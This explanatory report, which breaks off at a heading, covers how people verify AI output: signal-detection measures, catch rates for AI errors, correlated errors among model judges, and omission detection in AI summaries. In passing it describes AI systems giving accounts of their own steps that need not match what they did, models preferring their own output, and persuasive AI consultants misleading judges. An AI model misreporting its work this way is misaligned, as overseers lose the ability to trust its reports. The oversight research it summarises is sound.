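# The Skills Needed to Check AI Work Independently, and Whether Training Can Build Them

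## What does it mean to verify AI work independently, and how is the ability measured?

Independent verification of AI work means checking an AI system's output against evidence that does not come from that system. An overseer's job is to do this and then accept, correct or reject the output. The European Union's AI Act includes a duty to appoint competent overseers for high-risk systems, and many organisations count on such people as their last safeguard. Whether working adults have the skills for this job and whether a course can build them are empirical questions. People answering them tend to confuse the ability to tell wrong output from right with suspicion of all output. Training may improve that ability, or it may only make the checker more suspicious.

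### The overseer's task

Using an AI system well and overseeing it are different skills. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a task layer from an oversight layer. In the task layer, someone does a piece of work with the system, such as a radiologist reading a head scan with software that highlights suspected bleeding. In the oversight layer, someone monitors that work for risks and steps in when necessary, as when a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. One person can hold both roles, as the first radiologist does when overriding a false finding. Prompting belongs to the task layer, so a person can be very good at getting a useful draft out of a language model and still be unable to tell when part of it is wrong.

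Approving AI work is also different from verifying it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), warns that simply adding a human to a decision process does not ensure better outcomes. A click on "approve" shows only that someone was present. Many systems now also display an account of their own steps (criteria parsed, sources compared, result verified). Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that such an account is a narrative of diligence and need not match what the system did. Approving those steps can feel like checking, but someone who looks no further is still relying on the system's own account.

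According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise that something is wrong and the power to act on it. An employer can grant the power, along with the time, while training might build the ability to recognise problems.

### One briefing, four errors

An invented case shows what recognition involves. A manager at a health authority must decide whether to keep paying for a falls-prevention programme in care homes. An AI system condenses a 60-page evaluation into a two-page briefing, and a colleague checks the briefing before the manager sees it. Nearly everything in it is right, but it has four faults.

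The evaluation discloses on page 41 that the homes with the highest rates of falls dropped out before the final count. The briefing omits this, and nothing on its two pages looks odd, so rereading them does not help. Finding the omission takes sustained reading, because the colleague has to read the evaluation itself closely enough to register the disclosure on page 41 and then notice that the briefing leaves it out.

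The briefing also contains a wrong rate. It lists 120 falls among 800 residents before the programme and 90 among 600 afterwards, with the comment that the rate of falls dropped by 25%. The *number* of falls dropped by 25%. The rate was 15 per 100 residents both times. Proportional reasoning catches this: comparing quantities as ratios, rates and shares, and judging whether their size is plausible. (Put beside the omission, the figure is worse than it looks. The homes with the highest rates had left, and the overall rate still did not improve.)

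The next item to check is a citation to a trial, given as support for the claim that programmes like this one prevent hip fractures. The trial is real and its authors are respectable, but they measured balance, not fractures. A reader can discover this only by opening the trial. Source checking includes catching such mismatches and judging whether a source deserves any trust.

The text ends with the false claim that sedatives have no bearing on falls in older people, written in the same even tone as the rest. Fluency is how easily a text reads, whether or not it is true, so it gives no sign of the error. A colleague who has learned to distrust fluent answers will look the claim up, but a nurse or pharmacist will already know it is false.

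That last difference is why subject knowledge stands apart from the four general capacities. It is evidence from outside the system that the checker already has, while the general capacities mostly show a checker where to look for such evidence. Subject knowledge also improves the other four, since someone who has run evaluations looks for drop-outs before reading about them. Distrust of fluency helps least by itself, because the true sentences in the briefing are as fluent as the false one, and distrusting them all doesn't identify the error.

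### Degrees of independence

Suppose the colleague does have doubts about the sedatives. The easiest check is to ask the same system whether it is sure. Auditors call evidence gathered this way "inquiry". Under *AS 1105*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for audit evidence, asking a company's own staff is never enough by itself to support a conclusion about a relevant claim in the accounts. This is only an analogy for AI, but it fits well. If anything, the AI case is worse, because language models show what Chen and colleagues list as self-preference, a tendency to rate their own output higher because it is more familiar to them.

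Asking a second model seems much better. How much better depends on whether the two models make different mistakes, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this. They had language models choose the better of two answers where the right choice was already known, and recorded which items each model got wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different developers, and each was right 91 to 93% of the time. Their errors, though, had an average correlation of 0.56, and the models erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. A standard formula turns this into an effective number of judges:

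effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, so the second and third add little new information. Hossain and colleagues caution that this figure does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be, but voting did not help much in their tests either. On the main dataset, the vote of the three models was right 93.3% of the time, against an average of 92% for a single model. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the vote scored 68% and the average single model 71%.

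The evidence conflicts on whether it helps to pick the second model from another company. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors overlapped more between models from the same developer, which suggests that switching should help. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among the strongest models, with an average correlation of 0.42 across developers and 0.40 among three models from Google. Both studies found that more accurate models share more of their errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same pattern. A second model is therefore likely to become a weaker check as models improve. It is still useful when it contradicts the first, because at least one of them must be wrong and the checker knows where to start looking.

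Checking AI work independently starts with evidence from outside the models. The PCAOB standard treats evidence as more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source independent of the company rather than from the company's internal sources, when auditors obtain it directly rather than indirectly, and when it is an original document rather than a copy. Most of this ranking still applies if "AI system" replaces "company". The original document is the evaluation in the case of the omission and the trial in the case of the citation.

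The standard also defines several procedures an auditor can use. Recalculation is checking the arithmetic, which is enough to verify the 25% if the counts are right. If the system miscopied the counts, the colleague needs to go back to the evaluation. Reperformance is doing a procedure again, such as counting the falls from the homes' own incident logs. Observation is watching the work happen, such as visiting a home to see whether the night staff log falls at all, but it covers only the moment of the visit, and people may behave differently when watched. Under the standard, more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for that evidence being poor, so agreement among ten models about sedatives cannot replace a pharmacology reference.

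A human checker is not automatically independent either. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) notes that a reviewer and a second model may both rely on the same incorrect reference material.

### Hits, false alarms and d'

An overseer's overall accuracy can hide how well they catch AI errors. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and news headlines. It compared the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's answer and then decides, with one in which a person and the AI judge separately and a second person settles any disagreement. Accuracy with separate judgement was about 4.5 percentage points higher overall, but about 12 points lower in the cases where the AI was wrong. The whole advantage came from the 77% of cases in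 which the AI was right. Separate judgement would therefore suit an organisation that wants good decisions overall, but not one that wants to catch AI errors.

Signal detection theory does. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a way to analyse the oversight of AI. Each decision has one of four outcomes. Rejecting a wrong answer is a hit, and accepting it is a miss. Rejecting a right answer is a false alarm, and accepting it is a correct acceptance. The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that the checker rejects. (Berger and colleagues count the other way round, so that following correct advice is a hit. This reverses the sign of the threshold measure below and leaves d' alone.)

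Two quantities follow from the two rates. Discrimination, written d', is how well the checker tells wrong output from right output:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A checker who rejects wrong and right answers at the same rate has a d' of 0, however strict or lenient the checker.

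The other quantity is readiness to reject, meaning how much doubt a checker needs before rejecting an answer. The theory's name for it is the criterion, c, and Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formula:

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A lower c means that less doubt is enough.

Now take an invented checker who attends a course on AI errors.

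| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (hit rate) | 50% | 70% |
| Right answers rejected (false-alarm rate) | 10% | 22% |
| d' | 0 − (−1.282) = 1.28 | 0.524 − (−0.772) = 1.30 |
| c | 0.64 | 0.12 |

The course organisers can truthfully say that she now catches 70% of errors, up from 50%, but her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d') has hardly changed. She rejects more right answers as well as more wrong ones. With her old d', simply lowering her threshold until she rejected 22% of right answers would have given her a hit rate of about 69.5%, so a memo asking her to be stricter might have done as much as the course. A real gain in skill would look like catching 70% of errors while still rejecting only 10% of right answers, which is a d' of about 1.81.

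Suppose she checks 1,000 AI answers at work, and 100 of them are wrong. Before the course, she catches 50 errors and rejects 90 good answers. Afterwards, she catches 70 errors and rejects 198 good answers, so her share of correct decisions falls from 86% to about 77%. On a classroom test where half the answers are wrong, the same change raises her score from 70% to 74%. Percentage correct depends on how common errors are in the test, which in principle doesn't affect d'.

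A lower threshold can be the right choice. If a missed error could kill a patient and a false alarm takes ten minutes to resolve, she probably should reject more. In Gan and Gan's simulation of an organisation that has lost its automated checker, letting false alarms rise from 5% to 20% raises error detection from 21.5% to 50.6% with no added skill. But this is a decision about how to trade missed errors against false alarms, which an employer can make without buying any training.

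Thresholds do move by themselves in experiments. Benk and Miller gave 290 people word puzzles in which they had to judge whether a theme was present, some with an AI recommendation that was right 70% of the time. Those who saw recommendations needed less evidence before declaring a theme present than those who had no AI, while neither accuracy nor d' differed reliably between the groups. Knowing more about the task went with better discrimination and had no effect on the threshold. Chen and colleagues found a more drastic shift in language models acting as overseers. In one model, false alarms climbed from 58 to 96% as the account of steps attached to each answer grew more detailed. Across the five models they tested, the hit rate was above 99% from the start, so the extra suspicion had almost no errors left to catch. (Two of the five barely shifted, and none of this shows how people would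 react to the same accounts.)

The formula for d' assumes that doubts about right answers vary as much as doubts about wrong answers, and rates of exactly 0 or 100% need a correction because z is not finite there. Small tests also give noisy results. Gan and Gan estimate that d' has a standard error of about 0.25 with 100 wrong and 100 right cases, so a trial of that size on one person could easily miss a modest improvement or show one that didn't happen.

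### What a training claim has to show

A claim that training builds overseers has to pass three tests. The obvious one is whether people get better at discrimination, or telling right answers from wrong ones. The assessment must include right answers as well as wrong ones, because a person who rejects everything catches every error. There must also be a comparison group. In Benk and Miller's experiment, every group discriminated better in the second ten puzzles than in the first ten, including the people who had no AI help. In a before-and-after study of a course, that improvement would have looked like an effect of the teaching.

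Another consideration is transfer, the use of a trained skill on tasks or in settings that differ from the training. A checker who has practised on a dozen invented citations may become excellent at spotting them but could still miss the error in the briefing, where the trial was real and the fault lay in what it had measured. Gan and Gan therefore want assessments, as part of a fuller protocol for employers, to use cases that the checkers have never seen and that other people have independently judged. The cases also have to resemble the work, since ten short quiz items with easily spotted errors are poor preparation for finding one on page 41.

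Retention is how much of the skill remains after a period without training, so a score from the last hour of a workshop doesn't measure it. Gan and Gan recommend repeating comparable tests after different lengths of time in the job. They also recommend testing people without their usual automated checker, since a good score with the tool switched on may be mostly due to the tool.

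## How often do people catch AI errors, and does knowing the subject decide it?

People with no training in checking AI output tend to miss about half of its errors, and often more. Four research teams found roughly this in 2025 and 2026, among checkers including food-aid caseworkers, online freelancers, technology employees and teachers. Knowing the subject helps, but less reliably than one might expect. Some of the caseworkers abandoned correct answers they would probably have reached on their own.

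### Catch rates without special training

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits on their own line of work. The test had 45 multiple-choice questions on the rules of SNAP, the US food-aid programme once known as food stamps. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each. The researchers set these suggestions in advance and varied how many were wrong, so the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53 to 100% across participants. They asked everyone not to look anything up.

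The suggestions helped on balance, with an average score of 49% without them and 70% with them, but wrong suggestions did harm. On the 35 questions where at least some participants saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers were right 38% of the time with no suggestion, 73% with a right one, and about 19% with a wrong one, which is slightly worse than blind guessing. The hit rate, or the share of wrong suggestions they rejected, is therefore at least 19%. It could be higher, because a caseworker who rejects a wrong suggestion may still pick another wrong option, so these figures can't be used to calculate d', the measure of how well someone tells wrong output from right. The false-alarm rate was 27%, the share of right suggestions they passed over on the same questions. Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

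In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people on subjects that most of them did not know. In the first of two studies, 192 online participants answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, then chatted with GPT-3.5, a model from early 2023, and answered again. The researchers told participants that the assistant was usually but not always right, and that they could not use outside sources. The researchers had picked the questions so that the model's direct answer was right for exactly three of each person's four.

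Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after chatting with the model. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answer every time. On the one question in four that the model got wrong, 72 of the 192 people (37.5%) ended up with the right answer. That overstates how often people caught the error themselves, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the chat. The researchers credited only 40 people with reaching the right answer by drawing out contradictions or piecing information together. The 71% score implies that participants also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers, which gives a d' of about 0.6.

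Neither of those experiments let people use outside evidence. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, let checkers see their agent's trace, a step-by-step record of its actions with screenshots. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser for its user. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

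In the first study, participants worked alongside the agent and could correct it. One task was to calculate what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In the second, participants judged finished runs with the help of three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. (Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative.)

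In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display and compared it with the standard trace. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely. Average accuracy was 73% with the standard trace and 77% with the new display. The published averages imply that people caught the same number of wrong answers with each, 13 of 24, and that the whole difference came from two false alarms with the standard trace and none with the new display. When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale against 3.6, but with so few participants the size of that gap is very uncertain.

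The fourth team, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, used seeded errors, known mistakes planted to see whether checkers find them. Twelve people with a degree and teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons for the same videos and marked how far they agreed with each. The researchers had shifted some of the AI scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 26 usable seeded errors. They told the raters to verify and not to copy, but did not mention the planted scores. The raters disagreed with 44% of the seeded errors and with 10% of the sound scores:

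d' = z(44%) − z(10%) = −0.15 − (−1.28) = 1.13

Larger errors were easier to catch. People caught 29% of scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

| Study | Checkers | Wrong output caught | Right output rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gosciak and colleagues | 94 caseworkers | at least 19% | 27% | cannot be calculated |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 192 online participants | 37.5% | about 18% | about 0.6 |
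| Dong and colleagues | 12 people with teaching experience | 44% | 10% | 1.13 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study, standard trace | 12 technology employees | 54% | 8% | about 1.5 |

The tasks differ too much to rank the checkers. Still, checkers were better at telling correct AI work from incorrect in the two studies where they could go back to the video or the website. This would be expected if outside evidence matters, but people with access to it won't necessarily use it well.

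### Not checking, not seeing, not acting

An error can get past someone who doesn't check, someone who checks but doesn't see it, or someone who sees it and lets it through. More time or motivation might help people who don't check, and better skills or knowledge might help people who check but miss the error. People who notice errors and let them through may need authority, or a clear rule about what is acceptable.

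Several of the technology employees looked into the agent's trace only if the final answer seemed odd. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Such trust may be common at work. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite a survey in which Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, though such self-reports are weak evidence of what people did.

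The second study by Recchia and colleagues, by contrast, required extensive checking. They hired 106 UK freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, in much the same fields as before. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read an answer from GPT-4 (again a 2023 version, and right 75% of the time), and then researched it online for about 20 minutes while recording their screens, which adds up to 16 hours per person. Participants without further help were right 74% of the time, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer.

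On average, participants were also more confident in the AI's answer after researching it than before, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat to tell the two apart. The researchers attributed the rise to confirmation bias, in which people who find support for any one claim in an answer become surer of its conclusion. Confidence in wrong answers also rose among the 39 participants who could earn $15 for each right answer.

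Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. The researchers wrote or reworded the questions so that nobody could find the answers by pasting them into a search engine, and an outsider who reads around a point of evidence law may find material that does seem to favour the wrong side. A small comparison group of ten people did the research without seeing an AI answer and averaged 73%. Seeing the AI's answer therefore made no obvious difference to overall accuracy.

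Microsoft's timings also suggest that people can look for errors and still not see them. With the standard trace, people who caught an error spent an average of 271 seconds on the task, and people who missed one spent 252. In the second study, those who missed errors often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. In the third, many checked the arithmetic, or whether the screenshots matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere.

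It was rarer in these studies for people to notice an error but not correct it. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Two people noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington state. They asked it for residents' prices, but it failed to supply them. Another participant saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that this was good enough.

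The raters in Dong and colleagues' study gave their own ratings before they saw the AI's scores. They then revised only 21% of their ratings where the AI score was a seeded error and 17% where it was sound. Dong and colleagues report that experts often recognised a bad AI score without changing their rating, but a rater who disagrees with a wrong score is right to keep her own. A fair test of whether people fail to act on errors they recognise would need a task in which the AI's error stands unless they correct it.

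Of the three failures, looking at an error without noticing it has the best evidence here, perhaps partly because these participants had agreed to spend their time checking. Outside a laboratory, not checking could easily be the bigger problem, and some of the technology employees predicted it would be for them.

### Subject knowledge against general skill

In an early and encouraging study, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a language model answered exam-style knowledge questions and reading-comprehension questions better than the model alone or people without it. Participants said it helped to cross-examine the model and ask it for specific facts. If that is why they did better, a general skill in questioning could make up for not knowing the subject.

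Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and came to doubt it. On the knowledge questions, participants were less likely to be right when their conversation went beyond one exchange, and a replication showed the same pattern. This fits a much simpler strategy, in which people answer for themselves when they know the answer and otherwise take the model's. Human and model together would then beat either one because they know different things, without anyone catching the model's errors. The advantage would shrink as models learn more of what people know. The reanalysis is only suggestive, because people presumably asked more questions when an item was hard, which would produce the same pattern. The simple strategy also does not explain the gain in reading comprehension.

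The narrator of one teaching video placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, although it happens before meiosis begins. The AI system flagged the mistake, but all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The raters' teaching experience did not make up for not knowing the biology. Dong and colleagues left out any seeded error that a rater could not verify from the video, so their 44% applies to errors that careful viewing could reveal. Raters would probably have caught a smaller share of errors that require outside knowledge.

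Yet the caseworkers' results show that people can know the answer and still be misled by a wrong suggestion. On the easiest of the 35 questions, the control group's answers were right 75% of the time. Caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion were right only 30% of the time, although they came from the same pool and most of them presumably knew the answers too. There were only four of these easy questions, but the gap also appeared on eleven questions of medium difficulty, where the figures were 54% and 22%. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that people were not confident enough in what they knew to overrule the chatbot. Years of experience were only weakly associated with accuracy. A checker seems to need both knowledge of the subject and the willingness to trust that knowledge over a plausible suggestion.

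There is little evidence that general reasoning ability helps people catch AI errors. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues tested participants' numeracy, formal logic and ability to resist tempting wrong answers. Accuracy on the main task correlated weakly with numeracy (0.25) and formal logic (0.15), and had no reliable relation to resisting tempting answers. Both weak correlations disappeared in fuller statistical models. In the second study, experience of medicine, law or invented languages did not predict performance either. This is only weak evidence against the value of subject knowledge, because participants answered just yes or no about their experience, and experience of medicine could be expected to help only with the questions on surgery.

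Skill at research may be different. Among the ten people who worked without an AI answer, scores ranged from 50 to 90%. Two of them scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen the AI's answers. The questions were designed to be hard for outsiders, so some people seem able to find answers through research that others can't find in the same 20 minutes. But ten people is a very small sample, and we can't tell from the scores whether the best two searched better or simply knew more already. If they searched better, a course might be able to teach that skill.

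Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, interviewed 129 people who had signed up for its courses for *How people check Claude's work* (September 2026). Sixty-two of them named something that made checking difficult, most often a lack of subject expertise. Anthropic had expected the most common answer to be time pressure. One user watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's gardening advice. About half of the participants (51%) described checking against something outside the conversation, but that count includes asking another AI, which is a weaker check because models share many of their errors.

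A developer conducted these interviews about its own product, using a program that runs on Claude. The participants were volunteers, mostly experienced users, and nobody tested whether their checks worked. The interviews are therefore a useful account of what keen users find hard, but they can't establish how much expertise improves the rate at which people catch errors.

### Where a cheap test can replace expertise

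*Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) uses university mathematics to offer an explanation of why expertise matters so much in some cases and hardly at all in others. Some checks are "bounded", meaning that a person can easily confirm an answer without redoing the work. Suppose an AI system claims that multiplying the vector (1, 1) by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) only stretches it, by a factor of 3. Finding such vectors takes some training, but a student who could never have found this one can still be certain that the claim is right after doing a few sums: 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3, so the result is (3, 3).

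Other checks have no such shortcut. A system may do perfect algebra but model a population with a curve that rises for ever when the real population will level off. To see the mistake, a checker needs to understand the situation about as well as the person who should have built the model. Osano argues that AI is most useful for this sort of open-ended work, so checking is hardest where people most want to delegate. This is an argument, not an experimental finding, but it fits the behaviour of the technology employees, who checked the sums and screenshots but found it much harder to judge whether the agent had searched thoroughly enough.

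People can often put expert work into a form that is easy to test. Someone who cannot read a program can still run it on cases with known correct results, and the Claude users who worked with code mostly relied on tests. But a test covers only what its writer thought of. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that weak tests, together with solutions that had leaked to the models, inflated success rates several-fold on SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming problems.

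If a proof is written in a formal language, a program called a proof assistant can verify every step, so the reader need not follow any of them. The reader still has to know that the formal statement means what it should. Before Google DeepMind's AlphaProof attempted problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had to translate them into a formal language. A non-expert could trust that AlphaProof had proved the formal statements, but had to rely on the experts to have translated the problems correctly.

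Decomposition means splitting an answer into small claims that a person can look up one at a time. Recchia and colleagues tried a version of this in their second study, giving half of the freelancers a list of questions to research that GPT-4 had written about its own answer. For a Lojban translation, the questions covered the exact meaning of each disputed word and then the grammar that joined them. The group with the lists scored 73%, and the group without them scored 74%.

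This was not a strong test of the idea, because experts judged that only about 40% of the questions would send a non-expert in a useful direction. The result is mainly evidence against poor decomposition. Writing a good list requires knowing where such answers usually go wrong. Even a good list covers only the claims a text makes, not what it omits. Every item on a list for the falls-prevention briefing could be true, and the list still wouldn't show that the briefing left out the drop-outs.

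A simpler aid did somewhat better. In the first study, half of the participants read the model's arguments for *both* answers before chatting with it. They were more accurate than the other half when the model's own answer was wrong, with no detectable loss when it was right. That would mean they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the group's overall accuracy was not reliably higher.

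These methods still require subject knowledge, but not from everyone who uses them. An expert can write the tests, agree the formal statement or draw up the list once, and many other people can then apply them. For routine work with a recognisable right answer, this may be a better use of an expert's time than reading the work again. It helps little with one-off judgements that nobody has written a test for.

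### More capable systems and more output

Better AI systems make fewer errors, but people may find the remaining ones harder to catch. In an experiment that Recchia and colleagues describe, Khan and colleagues (2024) had AI "consultants" argue for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. As the consultants got stronger, judges agreed with them more often and became less accurate. A model in ordinary use does not argue for the wrong answer half the time, so the experiment probably exaggerates the danger. Even so, many of the people who beat GPT-3.5 in Recchia's first study did so by noticing that it contradicted itself, and they would have fewer chances to do this with a more consistent model.

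Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together tended to outperform either one alone when the people were better than the AI at the task. When the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. Margondai and colleagues caution that most of those experiments used simple classifiers that predate current language models, and that the results varied greatly.

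More errors can get past a checker when a more accurate system is used for more work. Suppose a checker has the 44% catch rate and 10% false-alarm rate from the teaching-video study. If she reviewed 1,000 outputs from a system that is wrong a quarter of the time, she would catch 110 errors, miss 140 and reject 75 good outputs. Her employer might then buy a system that is wrong only 5% of the time and, because it is so accurate, use it for ten times as much work. The 10,000 outputs would contain 500 errors, and at the same rates she would catch 220 and miss 280, twice as many as before. She would also reject 950 good outputs, so about four in five of her rejections would be mistaken.

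The example also assumes that she can keep up. At the 20 minutes per answer that the freelancers spent, one person would need about 476 seven-hour days to check 10,000 outputs. The caseworkers took a median of 37 seconds per question with a chatbot suggestion and 38 without, so they did not slow down to scrutinise the suggestions. At 37 seconds each, 10,000 outputs would take about 15 days. But the caseworkers mostly failed to resist wrong suggestions, and the freelancers did no better overall than if they had accepted everything, so an employer has little reason to adopt either pace.

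With the new Microsoft display, people who caught an error took about 230 seconds instead of 271, a saving of 15%. Many of the technology employees wanted to leave agents running while they did something else and review the results later. One of them said that after a missed moment, "it's hard for me to go back." Savings of about 15% can't make up for a tenfold increase in output, so an employer with that much more to check has to hire more checkers, build cheap tests for as much of the work as possible, or decide which outputs will go out without a real check.

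## What does sustained reading add to checking, and can it be trained?

Finding what an AI system has left out usually takes sustained reading of the original, because quick tests and lists of claims do not reveal omissions. This reading is often the slowest part of an overseer's job.

### The steps of close checking

The colleague who checks the falls-prevention briefing starts with its purpose, which is to help the manager decide about funding. The colleague therefore reads the evaluation for anything that bears on whether the programme reduced falls, and can skim the rest.

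The colleague also has to build a mental model of what happened, in what order and to whom. The briefing includes 800 residents before the programme and 600 afterwards. Someone picturing actual care homes may wonder what happened to the other 200. The briefing doesn't explain the difference, which is a good reason to open the evaluation.

A mental model of the text also makes it easier to notice contradictions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, describe an audit of three commercial AI scribes, systems that turn a medical consultation into a clinical note. Two of the scribes included physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. Each sentence in such a note can look normal, so a reader will notice the problem only by remembering that the doctor and patient were not in the same room.

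Readers can find inventions and distortions in a summary by looking up each statement in the original, and omissions by going through the original and checking whether each important point appears in the summary. Citations don't help with omissions, because a missing fact has no link to follow. They help only partly with inventions and distortions. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that ChatGPT and NotebookLM link statements to their sources, but the user still has to decide whether the source supports the statement.

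*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) presents an automatic method for detecting omissions, and the idea behind it explains why nobody can find them by reading the summary alone. The method changes one fact in the original and measures how much that changes the likelihood a language model assigns to the same summary. If the likelihood hardly changes, the summary probably never expressed that fact. The colleague can do a version of this mentally by imagining a second evaluation, identical to the first except that the homes that dropped out had ordinary rates of falls. An AI system could condense either evaluation into the same two pages. However carefully the colleague reads those pages, they can't tell which evaluation the AI system condensed, and the manager's decision may depend on which one it was.

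### How well people find omissions

Omissions are common in AI summaries, at least in medicine, where most of the evidence comes from. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a clinician review of nearly 13,000 AI-written sentences that found an omission rate of 3.45% and an invented-content rate of 1.47%. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians judged possible omissions that a tool had flagged in 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Both clinicians confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary, but both agreed on only 2.8.

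*For the record*, a paper on systems that write clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But the paper also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to catch, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

The most direct test is in *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Three clinicians completed 75 reviews of AI summaries, with the source text available, and marked important content that the summaries had left out. In 38 reviews they worked unaided and found 50.4% of the omissions. In the other 37, a tool highlighted source sentences it classified as important and probably missing from the summary. They found 60.3% with this help, a gain that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Reviews took just over 11 minutes either way.

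The paper's headline figure of 79.0% for the tool includes every omission that either the clinician marked or the tool highlighted. Of that, 18.7 points are omissions that the tool highlighted but the clinician did not mark. Perhaps the clinicians saw no need to mark them again. But when the researchers used a model to compare the edited summaries, omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without the tool.

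Some of the apparent misses may also be differences of opinion. GPT-5's labels determined which omissions counted, and they matched the clinicians' labels somewhat less well than two clinicians' labels matched each other. The 50.4% is therefore a rough estimate from three people, and because it is only a hit rate, it isn't enough to calculate d'.

The tool did not remove the need to read, either. On three sets of long documents, it had to highlight 62 to 72% of the original's sentences to find about nine in ten omissions, so a checker might as well read the whole original.

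Better access to evidence can also make people more suspicious of AI answers without changing what they do with them. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers worked with AI answers about scholarly papers, either with ordinary citations or with a display that matched individual claims to evidence. They trusted the AI text less with the evidence display, but edited it in much the same way. *PaperTrail* attributes the lack of change in editing to time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface.

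### Turning an absence into a question

Fox and colleagues found a way to make omissions easier to detect, although they tested it on language models, not people. They built clinical notes that each lacked one known fact and asked models to compare the notes with transcripts of the consultations. The best of the ordinary approaches, in which a model scores the whole note, hardly worked. A much better method was to list the facts in the transcript first and then check whether the note contained each one.

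| Method | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score for the note | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.13 |
| List of facts, with a separate check of each | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.24 |
| Listing and checking in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.20 |

The d' values are calculated from the published rates. The two listing methods discriminate about equally well, and the single prompt catches more incomplete notes mainly because it has a lower threshold for flagging a note. Fox and colleagues also tried new wording, voting among repeated answers, and automatically improving the ordinary prompts. These changed how many notes the models flagged but did not usefully improve how well they told incomplete notes from complete ones. Giving a model a list of facts to look for did improve its discrimination.

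Even the better methods missed most omissions, and they had trouble when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. Listing also made the models worse at finding invented content. In a small comparison using a second family of models, the overall score ranked the faulty note below its correct version in all 20 cases of added or altered content, while two versions of the listing method did so only 58% and 70% of the time. A checker who works only from the original's facts may overlook statements that have no basis in it.

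People may not share the models' weakness, but the reasoning behind the list applies to them too. "Does the briefing say how many homes left, and which ones?" gives a reader something specific to look for, unlike "Is anything missing?"

### Limits on attention

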